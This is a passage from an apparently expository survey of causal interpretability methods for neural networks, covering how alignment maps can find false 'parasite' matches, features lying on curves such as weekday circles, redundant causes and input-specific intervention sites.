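The network answers "A" if the sum of u1, u2 and u3 is positive and "B" otherwise. Inputs in class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u1 and u2 respectively. Inputs in class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate nothing. A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A". But only u3 is active, and no ordinary input of either class activates u3, so the experiment has confirmed the hypothesis through a mechanism that the network does not normally use.

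A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the example, the altered state leads to a third answer, "C", when a separate context value exceeds 0.75, while ordinary states lead to "C" only when it exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss this difference.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training of the alignment map. For each swap, the penalty grows with the distance between the altered state and the average of the ordinary states that have the values the swap is supposed to produce. In our gender example, the average for "feminine" is (1, −0.5), about 1.4 away from the altered state (0, 0.5). A map that brought the altered state closer to this average would lose the plural verb, so reducing the penalty would make the false hypothesis fit less well.

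Grant and colleagues tried the term on a language model with 7 billion parameters, and at small weights it brought altered states closer to ordinary ones without lowering IIA. They also trained a small network to sort points into ten classes, then compared maps trained only on outputs with maps trained only on a version of the term. With the term, the distance between altered and ordinary states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA rose slightly, from 0.997 to 0.9988. Across 30 trained maps, distance accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on classes left out of training, with greater distance predicting lower IIA. The term clearly helped in this simple setting, but Grant and colleagues warn that smaller departures only make hidden pathways less likely, since even a short move can cross into one.

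### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues show that a false match does not always leave the traces in unusual states that the remedy depends on. In their account, both halves of a false match can be directions that the network regularly uses for unrelated purposes, so neither has to be disconnected or dormant.

They define the two halves as follows, for a feature that is either true or false of each input:

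- A unit vector is a **discriminative direction** if, for some threshold δ_disc > 0, every state's component along it is above δ_disc when the feature is true and below −δ_disc when it is false.
- A unit vector is a **steering direction** if, for some threshold δ_steer > 0, the network gives the output meant for "true" whenever the component along it is above δ_steer, and the output meant for "false" whenever it is below −δ_steer.

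An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to push states along a steering direction that is causally independent of it. The theorem says that a suitable invertible linear map exists whenever the two directions are not parallel and

gap/spread > (max + δ_steer)/(2·δ_disc)

Here "gap" is the smallest distance between any ordinary state and a steering threshold, "max" is the largest size of any ordinary state's component along the steering direction, and "spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two states of the same class. The right side is the minimum strength with which the map must convert one kind of movement into the other for swaps between classes to always change the output. The left side is the maximum strength it can have before swaps within a class change the output too. The condition is that some strength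 lies between the two.

In the gender example, gap and max are both 0.5, δ_disc is about 1 and δ_steer is about 0. The condition then holds as long as sentences of the same gender differ by less than 2 on the gender unit. The conversion along w has strength ½, since a difference of 2 in g moves n by 1.

The proof shows that swaps within a class leave the network's output unchanged. That output matches the algorithm's only if the network's ordinary output already does, so the swaps between two women needed a separate rule.

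A general linear map can do more than a rotation because it can measure one direction and move the state along another. If it measures along r and moves the state along v, the new state is b + (r·(s − b))v, where r·v = 1. In a rotation, r and v must be the same. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions. δ_disc must exceed max + δ_steer, and states of the same class must also lie close together along the steering direction. The printed proof subtracts the steering direction where it should add it, but the result holds with the sign corrected. Our example meets these conditions, as it must, since w is a rotation's direction.

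### Gender, sentiment and the carry in language models

The team's experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the hidden state, apply an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and then swap one of those coordinates.

One experiment in Pythia 1B tested the hypothesis that the subject's gender controls the number of the verb. The maps were trained on 400 pairs of sentences, with no change as the target for pairs of the same gender. Slightly more flexible maps shifted the odds toward the predicted verb more than rotations did. Results in other models were mixed. In Qwen2 1.5B, swaps in the best layer multiplied the odds of the predicted verb by about 8 with a rotation and about 17 with the more flexible map. In GPT-2 Medium, both maps multiplied the odds by about 12. Even a rotation can therefore produce a sizeable effect for an implausible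 hypothesis. However, these are changes in odds, so "is" may remain the more likely verb if the model initially gave it a much higher probability.

A third experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The team trained a map to make the topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. On words left out of training, swaps between topics multiplied the odds of the intended answer by 37. But swaps within a topic, which should have had no effect, also shifted the odds by a factor of about 4.

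The carry in two-digit addition is more worrying because a researcher might well expect to find that variable. Rotations failed to align it in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

To see how the map produced its effect, the team took the two coordinates in layer 20, where the swaps worked best, and moved hidden states to points across that plane. They recorded how the answer changed at each point. The ordinary states lay in a central region where the answer didn't change, and within it, additions that need a carry were on one side and the rest were on the other. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay perpendicular to the direction separating these two groups. The map for gender and verbs showed the same pattern. When the team instead aligned the subject's number with the verb's number, which English does connect, the singular sentences already lay in the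 singular region and the plural ones in the plural region.

They then used the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by an amount other than 10. For every amount from 1 to 9, this worked in at least 96.6% of swaps. Nobody would conclude that Llama has a variable that adds 3 to its answer whenever the ones digits sum to 10 or more, so the success with 10 is very weak evidence that it has one that adds 10.

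Sutter and colleagues do not define "causally independent", which weakens their account. They offer two conditions and think either is usually sufficient. Either the two concepts are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction does not shift the boundary set by the other. For gender and verb number, English grammar is enough to establish independence. But a carry is supposed to affect the tens digit, so the claim of independence there depends on the experiments, which mapped the plane in only one layer. A model that used the carry earlier and kept only an unused trace of it by layer 20 would produce the same results.

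### Checks on a suspicious match

Mapping the outputs across the subspace is the most direct check. In the gender network, it shows that men and women both lie in the singular half of the plane. But it can miss an idle copy of a variable. Suppose the network has a unit c that always equals n but affects nothing, and we include plural subjects, for which n is 0.5. Along the direction halfway between c and n, singular and plural sentences lie in the correct regions and every swap works, even though the c component has no effect. The map also covers only the chosen plane, and if each point uses one randomly chosen prompt, it can miss effects that depend on context.

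Ablation, which means removing a subspace, tests whether the network needs it. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two carry dimensions from layer 20, Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average. If the model relied on this subspace to carry, many more answers should have been wrong. But other components can compensate for a missing one, so a small drop does not prove that the model normally ignores the subspace.

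Ablation can also make the opposite error. If we set the gender network's component along the false direction w to zero, the state for "the man" changes from (−1, −0.5) to (−0.25, 0.25), and the verb becomes plural. The network needs only n, which is half of w, but this test would lead us to conclude that it needs w itself.

Comparing the states that swaps produce with ordinary states catches the swaps along w, because they set g to 0, which no sentence does. The comparison can miss a map that measures g and moves the state along (1, ½). With "the man" as base and "the woman" as source, that map gives (1, 0.5), which is the state for "the women". This state is ordinary, but no sentence with a singular subject produces it. The opposite swap gives (−1, −1.5), which is unusual, so one has to check the swaps in both directions. The comparison will also flag departures from ordinary states that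 make no difference to the output.

Testing on new inputs exposes maps that have memorized their training examples, but a parasite feature can also work on new inputs. If we add plural subjects to the gender network, eight ordered pairs of states differ in gender. The swap along w, which we chose using only singular subjects, gives the predicted verb in all eight. In the language models, the false matches for sentiment and for names in GPT-2's MLP also had some effect on new words and sentences.

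*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which studies how language models keep track of the separate situations that a text sets up, combines several of these safeguards. It reports each learned subspace's result only as the margin over a random subspace and a baseline for leaked information, and it tests whether the subspace transfers to other types of case. It also trains separate subspaces for reporting and for reasoning and checks that each affects only its own task. These are better reasons for confidence than the linearity of its maps, which is the first reason it gives. However, a random subspace is a weak control for parasite features, because it will rarely combine a discriminative direction with a suitable steering direction, whereas training selects for such combinations. Fitting the same kind of map to an algorithm known to be false, as with adding 3, is a harder test.

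Intervening on the system's own variables also helps, where possible. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* uses systems with known equations to build six false abstractions. In one, x influences both m and y, but the abstraction claims that x influences y through m. In another, a backup path runs through two variables that the abstraction treats as inert. The strongest causal abstraction metrics detected these errors, while simpler measures generally did not. The false claim about m resembles the claim about gender. Changing g by itself would immediately refute the gender claim, because the verb would stay singular, but a swap along w never changes g by itself. In a language model, gender is spread over many neurons, so someone first has to find the direction that corresponds to g.

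## Features that lie on curves

DAS looks for a variable in a direction or a flat subspace, but some concepts seem to lie on curves. In several language models, the hidden states for the days of the week form a rough circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. People often call such features nonlinear, but they use the word for several different claims.

### What "nonlinear" can mean

The linear representation hypothesis is also imprecise. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), many papers use it mainly as an assumption that justifies linear tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders.

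The weakest claim is that a feature needs more than one linear dimension. For example, days of the week arranged in a circle need a plane. A rotation can still find that plane, and swapping both of its coordinates transfers the day exactly. Swapping only one coordinate can give a point that matches no day. If Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), taking the first coordinate from Thursday and the second from Monday gives (−0.90, 0), which points halfway between Thursday and Friday.

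A stronger claim is that the network uses position along a curve inside the subspace. The variable is then the angle around the circle, a nonlinear function of the plane's two coordinates. If the curve is continuous, positions between the days should also mean something.

The strongest claim is that no linear subspace isolates the variable. Agreement in the same-sign network is an example.

### Monday to Thursday

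In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give a statistical definition of a feature that needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are independent, like latitude and longitude, or that are never active together. A circle can't be split in either way. They grouped sparse autoencoder elements that point in similar directions and found circles for days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

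GPT-2 represents the days of the week on a circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" correctly, so the circle alone does not show that a model can calculate with it. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. In these two models, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to place each day on a circle. They then wrote another day's position into the hidden state and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. The effect would have been small if the models did not use the circle to compute the answer. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the results in Mistral suggest that the angle encodes the day.

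A straight path between two days leaves the circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1, with Monday as day 0 and Thursday as day 3. The two days are 6π/7 apart, so the midpoint of the line between them is cos(3π/7), or about 0.22, from the center. The days nearest the midpoint, Tuesday and Wednesday, are each about 0.81 away from it, which is nearly the distance between neighboring days (0.87). A path around the circle goes through both. The straight path also passes their angles, but its angle is closest to one of the two for only 29% of its length, compared with 67% on the circle.

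### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", grouped the hidden states at layer 28 by the correct answer, and averaged each group. They then fitted a smooth curve (a spline) through the averages in calendar order, and a second curve through the average output probabilities.

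For each pair of days, the team replaced the activation with 50 points along either the curve or the straight line. Probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbors along the line. They scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from the curve of ordinary outputs, so a lower score is better.

They also ran the test in reverse, starting from a path along the output curve and using optimization to find activations that would produce it. If the shape of the hidden states were incidental, these activations could have been anywhere that gave the right outputs. The R² columns show how closely the activations followed the fitted curve and, for comparison, a straight line.

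| Task | Output distance, curve | Output distance, line | R², optimized path | R², line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The reverse test is more convincing than the forward test. In the forward test, the curve has an advantage because it passes through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight line uses only Monday's and Thursday's. A fairer comparison would be a path of straight segments from each day to the next, which visits the same seven states without assuming anything about the shape between them. Beating the single line shows that the path from Monday to Thursday should pass through the days between, but not that a point between Monday and Tuesday means anything.

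Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they had to supply the order of the days, and that all their experiments changed outputs directly, not intermediate variables in an algorithm. The experiment that came closest to testing separate variables used words arranged on a 5 × 5 grid, which the model learned from random walks in its prompt. They fitted a curved surface to the hidden states. Moving along one axis of the surface shifted the predictions along the matching axis of the grid and had little effect on the other axis.

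### The gaps between the days

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined the parts of the curve between the days. They moved a weekday token's hidden state around the fitted curve in equal steps, but at layer 2 of the same model. The output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found, but the output follows the hidden state fairly directly that late in the model. Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. The effect was weakest along seven spokes, each running outward through one of the days.

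They then tried to fill the gaps between days on the circle by adding times of day to the input, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly toward Tuesday. Clock times shifted the state by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as large as those from clock times. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway to a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

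For sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", states mostly moved from one day's point straight toward the center, so they did not fill the gaps between days either.

This is good evidence against a continuous weekday variable, at least for the meanings the team tried. The variable could still be an angle with seven meaningful values. However, the names of the days are separate words, and their output scores explain a good part of the sensitivity pattern. Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify states that ordinary inputs produce. A concept with continuous values would allow a fairer test of whether a curve represents a continuous variable.

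### The mean of a distribution

The mean of a normal distribution is such a concept. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the team varied the mean from 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of 100, the hidden states formed a smooth curve.

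They then tried to move the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to one of 500 without changing the spread. Moving the last layer's state along the straight line toward the average state for 700 made the spread much too large. Moving it along a spline through the average states for intermediate means kept the spread much closer to 100.

The straight line could have worked, because only a rescaling step and a set of weighted sums separate the last layer from the log-probabilities. Without the rescaling, the halfway state would average the log-probabilities of the two endpoints. For normal distributions with means 300 and 700, that average gives a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. The line's failure therefore depends on the rescaling, or on differences between the model's outputs and true normal curves.

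A state with a wide spread is not necessarily unnatural. When the team switched the list's mean from 300 to 700 partway through, the predicted mean adapted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The straight path may pass near states that occur when the model's predictions are uncertain.

A linear probe with a different direction for each of nine values identified the mean with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 did worse on pairs of values further along the curve, so one direction can track the mean over a short range but not over the whole curve.

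### Six months after August

A curve in the hidden states can also lead researchers to infer the wrong algorithm. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B computes "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. If months lie on a circle, a natural but wrong guess is that the model moves six steps around it.

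They used DAS to choose subspaces, with up to 8 dimensions for months and days and 16 for hours and plain addition. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with an IIA above 95%. Just after the MLP, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, but they could swap the result almost perfectly. These results place the calculation in layer 18 but do not show whether it uses a circle of twelve months.

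The decisive test used sums such as 9 and 21, which both correspond to September and would share a position on a circle of twelve months. The team copied the result from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, and the model output different numbers for the two sums. It produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high are also counted. In the other direction, copying the result of "6+8=" into a month question produced "February". Across all months, such swaps produced the predicted answer about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

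Circles do play a part in the addition. The team trained probes on ordinary sums and found several circles, with periods including 2, 5 and 10. The angle on the period-10 circle gives the last digit. Changing these angles also changed the answers about months, days and hours, although the team had to enlarge the circles tenfold. Silencing 28 neurons in layer 18 cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

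These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the token that names the day, which changes the number that goes into the sum. The results here may also help explain why DAS failed to find a carry in the same model. On circles with periods of 10 and 100, adding the angles for two numbers gives the angle for their sum, with no separate carry.

### Onion representations

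A linear subspace can contain every circle described so far. The small recurrent networks mentioned earlier provide the clearest example of a code that no subspace isolates. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained these networks to read up to nine symbols and then repeat them, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They used a version of DAS that learned a rotation and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position in the sequence. When this failed for the smaller networks, they tried a subspace for each pair of neighboring symbols.

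| Hidden units | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Onion intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The smallest networks instead add up the symbols' vectors at different scales, which the team calls an onion representation. It works much like the digits of 472. No direction belongs to the tens digit, but adding 20 changes it from 7 to 9. The onion intervention does the same thing to a hidden state h:

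h′ = h + s_j·(e_new − e_old)

Here e_old and e_new are learned vectors for the old and new symbols, and s_j is a learned scale for position j, applied separately to each entry of the vector. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives it back as input, and removes it from the hidden state, so that the next symbol has the largest remaining scale.

The linear search worked in equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs back, so it is unlikely that it failed here because it is bad at finding subspaces in small networks. The onion intervention's results in the last column would be weak evidence on their own, because the intervention also succeeds in the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position.

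### Pretrained language models since 2025

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in August 2025 that they knew of no nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained language model. They already knew of the weekday circle but counted it as a linear feature with several dimensions. Engels and colleagues agree that it is linear in that sense.

The 2026 studies strengthen the case that some variables are positions on curves, with the mean of a distribution as the best example. They do not contradict the statement, because swapping the whole subspace that contains the curve would still transfer the variable.

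A real exception would be a variable that the network uses but that no linear subspace isolates. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports a nonlinear feature that governs whether two chat models refuse a request. The evidence is a flexible invertible map trained to change the models' behavior, but such maps can also fit algorithms that a network does not use. Kim argues that the feature is real because a linear map did much worse under the same training and because the nonlinear map worked mainly in the middle layers. The method still needs a test on a hypothesis known to be false, because a flexible map has more ways to succeed than a linear one and some layers may be easier to exploit than others.

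Nobody seems to have found a clear exception since August 2025, though one may well exist. Most searches have used linear methods, which would miss it.

### A new coordinate on a fixed list

Wurgaft and colleagues propose using positions on fitted curves as the units of causal analysis. They argue that fitting the curves to ordinary hidden states helps rule out the arbitrary maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. This restriction does help, because the hand-written map for the same-sign network relied on off-distribution states.

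But using a position on a curve adds a new kind of coordinate while keeping the fixed list. As with DAS, the researcher makes several choices before the test, now including the order of the values, and uses the same curve for every input. Hidden states rarely lie exactly on the curve, so the list also needs coordinates for their offset from it, and the researcher has to decide what happens to that offset when the position changes.

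Suppose a state at (0.5, 0), half the normal radius, represents Monday with some uncertainty. Rotating the state around the center to Thursday keeps its radius at 0.5. Adding the average Thursday state minus the average Monday state, as Gupta and colleagues did when they steered, moves it to (−1.40, 0.43), with a radius of about 1.47. If a smaller radius means less certainty, as their uncertainty experiment suggests, this second edit also raises the certainty above that of the average Thursday state.

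Rotation fails when all seven days shift together, which Gupta and colleagues found is mostly the effect of the preceding words in ordinary web text. If a passage moves every day by (0.5, 0), Monday is at (1.5, 0) and Thursday at (−0.40, 0.43). Adding the difference between the Monday and Thursday averages takes Monday exactly to Thursday. Rotating Monday around the original center gives (−1.35, 0.65), which is almost one radius away from Thursday.

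## Causes that change from one input to the next

With a fitted curve, as with a learned rotation, the researcher intervenes in the same place for every input. But an output can have different causes on different inputs, even in a very simple network.

### Either one is enough

In this example, units A and B are each 0 or 1, and the output is y = A OR B. The table shows y after we change one or both units.

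| A | B | y | After changing A | After changing B | After changing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When only one of the units A and B is 1, turning it off turns y off. When both are 1, turning off either one alone does nothing because the other keeps y at 1. Turning off both turns y off. A researcher who changes one unit at a time would conclude that y = 1 is due to A on some inputs, to B on others, and to neither when both are 1.

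The forest fire has the same structure if either lightning or a match alone is enough to start it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) points out that only removing both would stop the fire. So something can be a cause even if the effect would have happened without it.

Halpern and Pearl's original definition solves this problem with a contingency, which is a change we make to the circumstances before testing a cause. To test A, we first set B to 0. Then y is 1 if A is 1 and 0 if A is 0, so A = 1 is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is B = 1. Halpern and Pearl apply this to two arsonists. They suppose that the second match was not lit and ask whether the forest would then have burned without the first.

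Under the modified definition, we can hold B only at its actual value, 1, so A = 1 is not a cause by itself. The cause is "A = 1 and B = 1", and each half is only part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense. Under either definition, we have to set both units to 0 at once to test for the cause.

Redundancy also makes IIA less informative. Suppose we test the algorithm "y = A or B" but align A with a unit that affects nothing. Under the algorithm, swapping A leaves y unchanged if B is 1 in the base, or if A is the same in base and source. The unit therefore passes 12 of the 16 swaps. If we use only bases with B = 0, it passes 4 of 8, which is chance.

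### Components that back each other up

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interventions on networks systematically miss redundant causes. In an invented example, two neurons, a1 and a2, are both at 1, and the probability of an answer is σ(10·(a1 + a2) − 5), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. This probability is almost exactly 1. Setting one neuron to 0 lowers it to 0.993, and setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.007. A search that sets neurons to 0 one at a time and keeps those with a large effect would therefore discard both.

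A related problem is preemption, in which one cause prevents another from acting, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle before Billy's can hit it. GPT-2 Small has backup attention heads that start copying a name when researchers disable the heads that normally copy it, so disabling the main heads first would reveal the backups. Causes that act at the same time are harder to find because nothing indicates which components to remove together.

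It is unclear how often language models contain causes of this second kind. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes redundancy as ubiquitous in biological and artificial networks. But Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components acted together and any one of them would have been enough to produce the output. Similar components usually add to one another's effects, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. Both observations can be true, since two components can carry much the same information without either being sufficient for the output.

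Mueller does not recommend testing every combination of components, which would be impossible in a large model. The proposed remedies are to search greedily over sets, to use more varied inputs, and to activate components on inputs where they are normally inactive as well as removing them where they are active. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn the last idea into a procedure with two tests:

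- Noising starts from a run on an ordinary input and replaces one component's activation with its value from an altered input. This finds components that are all needed (an AND gate), because replacing any of them breaks the result.
- Denoising starts from a run on the altered input and restores one component's ordinary activation. This finds components of which any one is enough (an OR gate), because restoring any of them brings the result back.

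A connection that appears only in the noising results belongs to an AND gate, and one that appears only in the denoising results belongs to an OR gate. A connection that appears in both is additive, meaning its effect adds to those of other connections. The two tests need comparable thresholds, and Chen and colleagues warn that a mismatch can put additive connections in the wrong class.

The same-sign relation is also not among their three gates. Under this relation, if the ordinary and altered inputs must give different values of y, exactly one of h1 and h2 differs between them. Noising and denoising would both identify that unit, and the method would classify its effect as additive. On a pair of inputs where the other unit differs, the method would classify that unit's effect as additive too.

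A more direct way to check for backups is to remove the first circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this check to circuits that represent whether something is animate. With the main circuit removed from each of four models, a second search found almost nothing that could do the same job. This is good evidence against a compact backup, but there could still be one that is spread over many connections or that appears only on other kinds of text.

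### The hiker and the boulder

Mueller's other problem is that dependence does not always carry along a chain. In an example from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. Let R mean that the boulder rolls, D that the hiker ducks and L that the hiker lives:

D = R

L = (not R) or D

The boulder falls, the hiker ducks and the hiker lives, so R, D and L are all 1. If we set D to 0, the hiker dies, so L depends on D. If we set R to 0, the hiker doesn't duck, so D depends on R. But L does not depend on R, because the hiker also lives if no boulder falls.

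A component in a network may likewise have a large effect on an intermediate step and none on the output. Suppose component B depends on A, and C depends on B. C is sure to depend on A if A can give B every possible value and every path from A to C goes through B. Mueller thinks that single neurons and attention heads will rarely meet these conditions. A whole hidden state often does, but it is too large to explain much.

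For example, Pythia 70M, a small language model, predicts "4" after a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. An earlier study found a dictionary element in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but the study's circuit did not explain how the model computes that number. Mueller searched again, targeting that element's activation instead of the model's output, and found a chain from elements in the first layer that detect particular numbers, through elements that detect sequences of numbers, to elements that detect increasing sequences.

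The remedy is to keep components that matter only to the next step, and to read each arrow in a circuit as a claim about that step alone. This makes the circuit larger and harder to read. Mueller's search also found elements that respond to citations, probably because the test texts contained many citations. Varied data should help separate such details from the general mechanism.

### Sorting the inputs

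An average IIA does not show on which inputs an algorithm works, but *Bucketing the Good Apples* gives a procedure for finding them:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for one variable, with DAS or another method.
3. Make swaps in both directions between every two inputs, and link the inputs if both swaps give the predicted output. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, remove it, and repeat if necessary. Any inputs left at the end form the last group.
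4. Train a classifier to predict the group of a new input, either from labels that people supply or from the network's sparse autoencoder features.

The classifier fills a gap in the 2021 BERT study, which could not tell whether its algorithm applied to a new input.

The first task used a fine-tuned GPT-2 and the formula "(o1 and o2) or o3". A direction that seemed to track only o3 had an IIA of about 0.78 for the final answer. Swapping o3 alone gives the source's answer if o3 is true in the source, or if "o1 and o2" has the same value in both inputs. If each fact is independently true half the time, this happens in 13 of 16 cases, or 81%. That is close to the measured IIA, which supports the view that the direction tracks only o3.

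The procedure separated the inputs where "o1 and o2" is false from those where it is true, which suggested adding that conjunction to the algorithm as a variable. The researchers then repeated the process at an earlier location that partly matched the conjunction, and the groups differed in o1. They had recovered the formula's intermediate steps starting from only the final answer. Separate searches found o3 and o1 at the two locations that had produced the partial matches. The formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)" would give the same outputs through different steps.

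In the second task, Gemma 2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled the cup?" The proposed algorithm finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the name. Swapping the hidden state at layer 15 produced the algorithm's predicted output for only 24% of pairs. In most of the inputs that worked, the question was about one of the first three statements or the last one. A classifier based on this rule selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one based on sparse autoencoder features reached 98%.

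### Refining an explanation or rescuing it

Any hypothesis passes on a set of one input, because replacing a hidden state with itself changes nothing. Passing on a larger set counts as evidence only if some of the swaps between its inputs should change the output.

The result for Gemma meets this condition, because swapping between the first statement and the last should change the answer from one name to another. The earlier result for the languages of cities does not, because each of its two successful groups consisted mostly of cities with the same language. A classifier predicted the groups for new cities with 90% accuracy, but it only identifies more cities for which the test is uninformative. Even in the logic task, swaps test the final answer in only one of the groups. If "o1 and o2" is true, the answer is always true, so no swap within that group should change it.

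It also matters whether we can describe the group without first running the swaps. In the same-sign network, "y is 1 exactly when h1 is positive" is correct on every input where h2 is positive, and its opposite is correct wherever h2 is negative. It is better to add h2 to the algorithm, which then covers both groups without splitting the inputs. If there are instead ten units, and y is 1 when an even number of them are negative, then reducing y to a rule about h1 alone takes a separate rule for each of the 512 combinations of signs of the other nine. Each rule is correct, but together they form a lookup table that leaves out the simple explanation.

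A split therefore refines an explanation if it leads to a variable that belongs in the algorithm, but only explains away its failures if new data keep requiring new exceptions. By this standard, the rule about the position of the statement is more useful than the features that predict Gemma's groups more accurately, because a person can state the rule before seeing any results. The rule doesn't explain how the model retrieves names from the middle of the list. *Bucketing the Good Apples* acknowledges that the method needs someone to supply the task and an initial algorithm, and that most of its experiments involve one variable at a time.

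### A different site for each input

The place of intervention can also vary while the algorithm stays the same. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to choose the place. The hypernetwork receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the hidden states of the base and source runs, then selects a token position in each run and adjusts a subspace to suit the concept. In the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", for example, it might pair the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris". Swapping the subspace should make the model answer "France".

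They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with RAVEL, a benchmark about attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. A successful swap changes the chosen attribute and leaves the others alone. The table gives the average of the success rates for these two goals, in percent. MDAS is a version of DAS that trains for both goals but always intervenes on the last token of the name. The symmetric version of HyperDAS was trained to treat base and source alike when choosing tokens.

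| | Cities | Laureates | Occupations | Objects | Verbs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 67 | 75 | 69 | 91 | 77 | 76 |
| HyperDAS | 82 | 75 | 75 | 95 | 96 | 85 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | 84 | 74 | 68 | 96 | 63 | 77 |

The main objection is that the hypernetwork may perform computation that we then attribute to the language model. Sun and colleagues found that when the prompt was about Vienna's country and the instruction was to change Vienna's latitude, the hypernetwork learned to detect the mismatch and make no intervention. The country stayed the same, as it should, but the method had not separated latitude from country. They prevented this by hiding the part of the prompt that names the attribute.

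They also limited how the hypernetwork could combine tokens. When it could mix many hidden states, it scored well in training without finding a definite location, but then failed when the final test required one-to-one pairs of tokens.

These precautions make the results more credible, but the symmetric version raises a further doubt. Sun and colleagues suggest that if a variable has a location, it should be possible to read and write it there. For three-token city names, the ordinary version usually read from the last token and wrote to the one before it. The symmetric version loses most of the average advantage over MDAS, although results for cities still improve considerably. In layer 29, the ordinary version also often intervened on punctuation, which was not previously known to store such attributes.

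The same-sign network shows how much can be achieved by choosing the intervention site freely for each pair of inputs. Suppose a selector compares the base and source inputs. If exactly one neuron differs, it sets that neuron to its source value, and otherwise it changes nothing. Then y takes its source value in all 16 pairs, although each intervention changes at most one neuron and no fixed direction gets more than 12 right. But the selector must compute whether the signs agree in one input and not in the other, which is the relation we wanted to find in the network. As with nonlinear alignment maps, it would be a useful control to test the method on an algorithm known to be false.

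### The same output for a different reason

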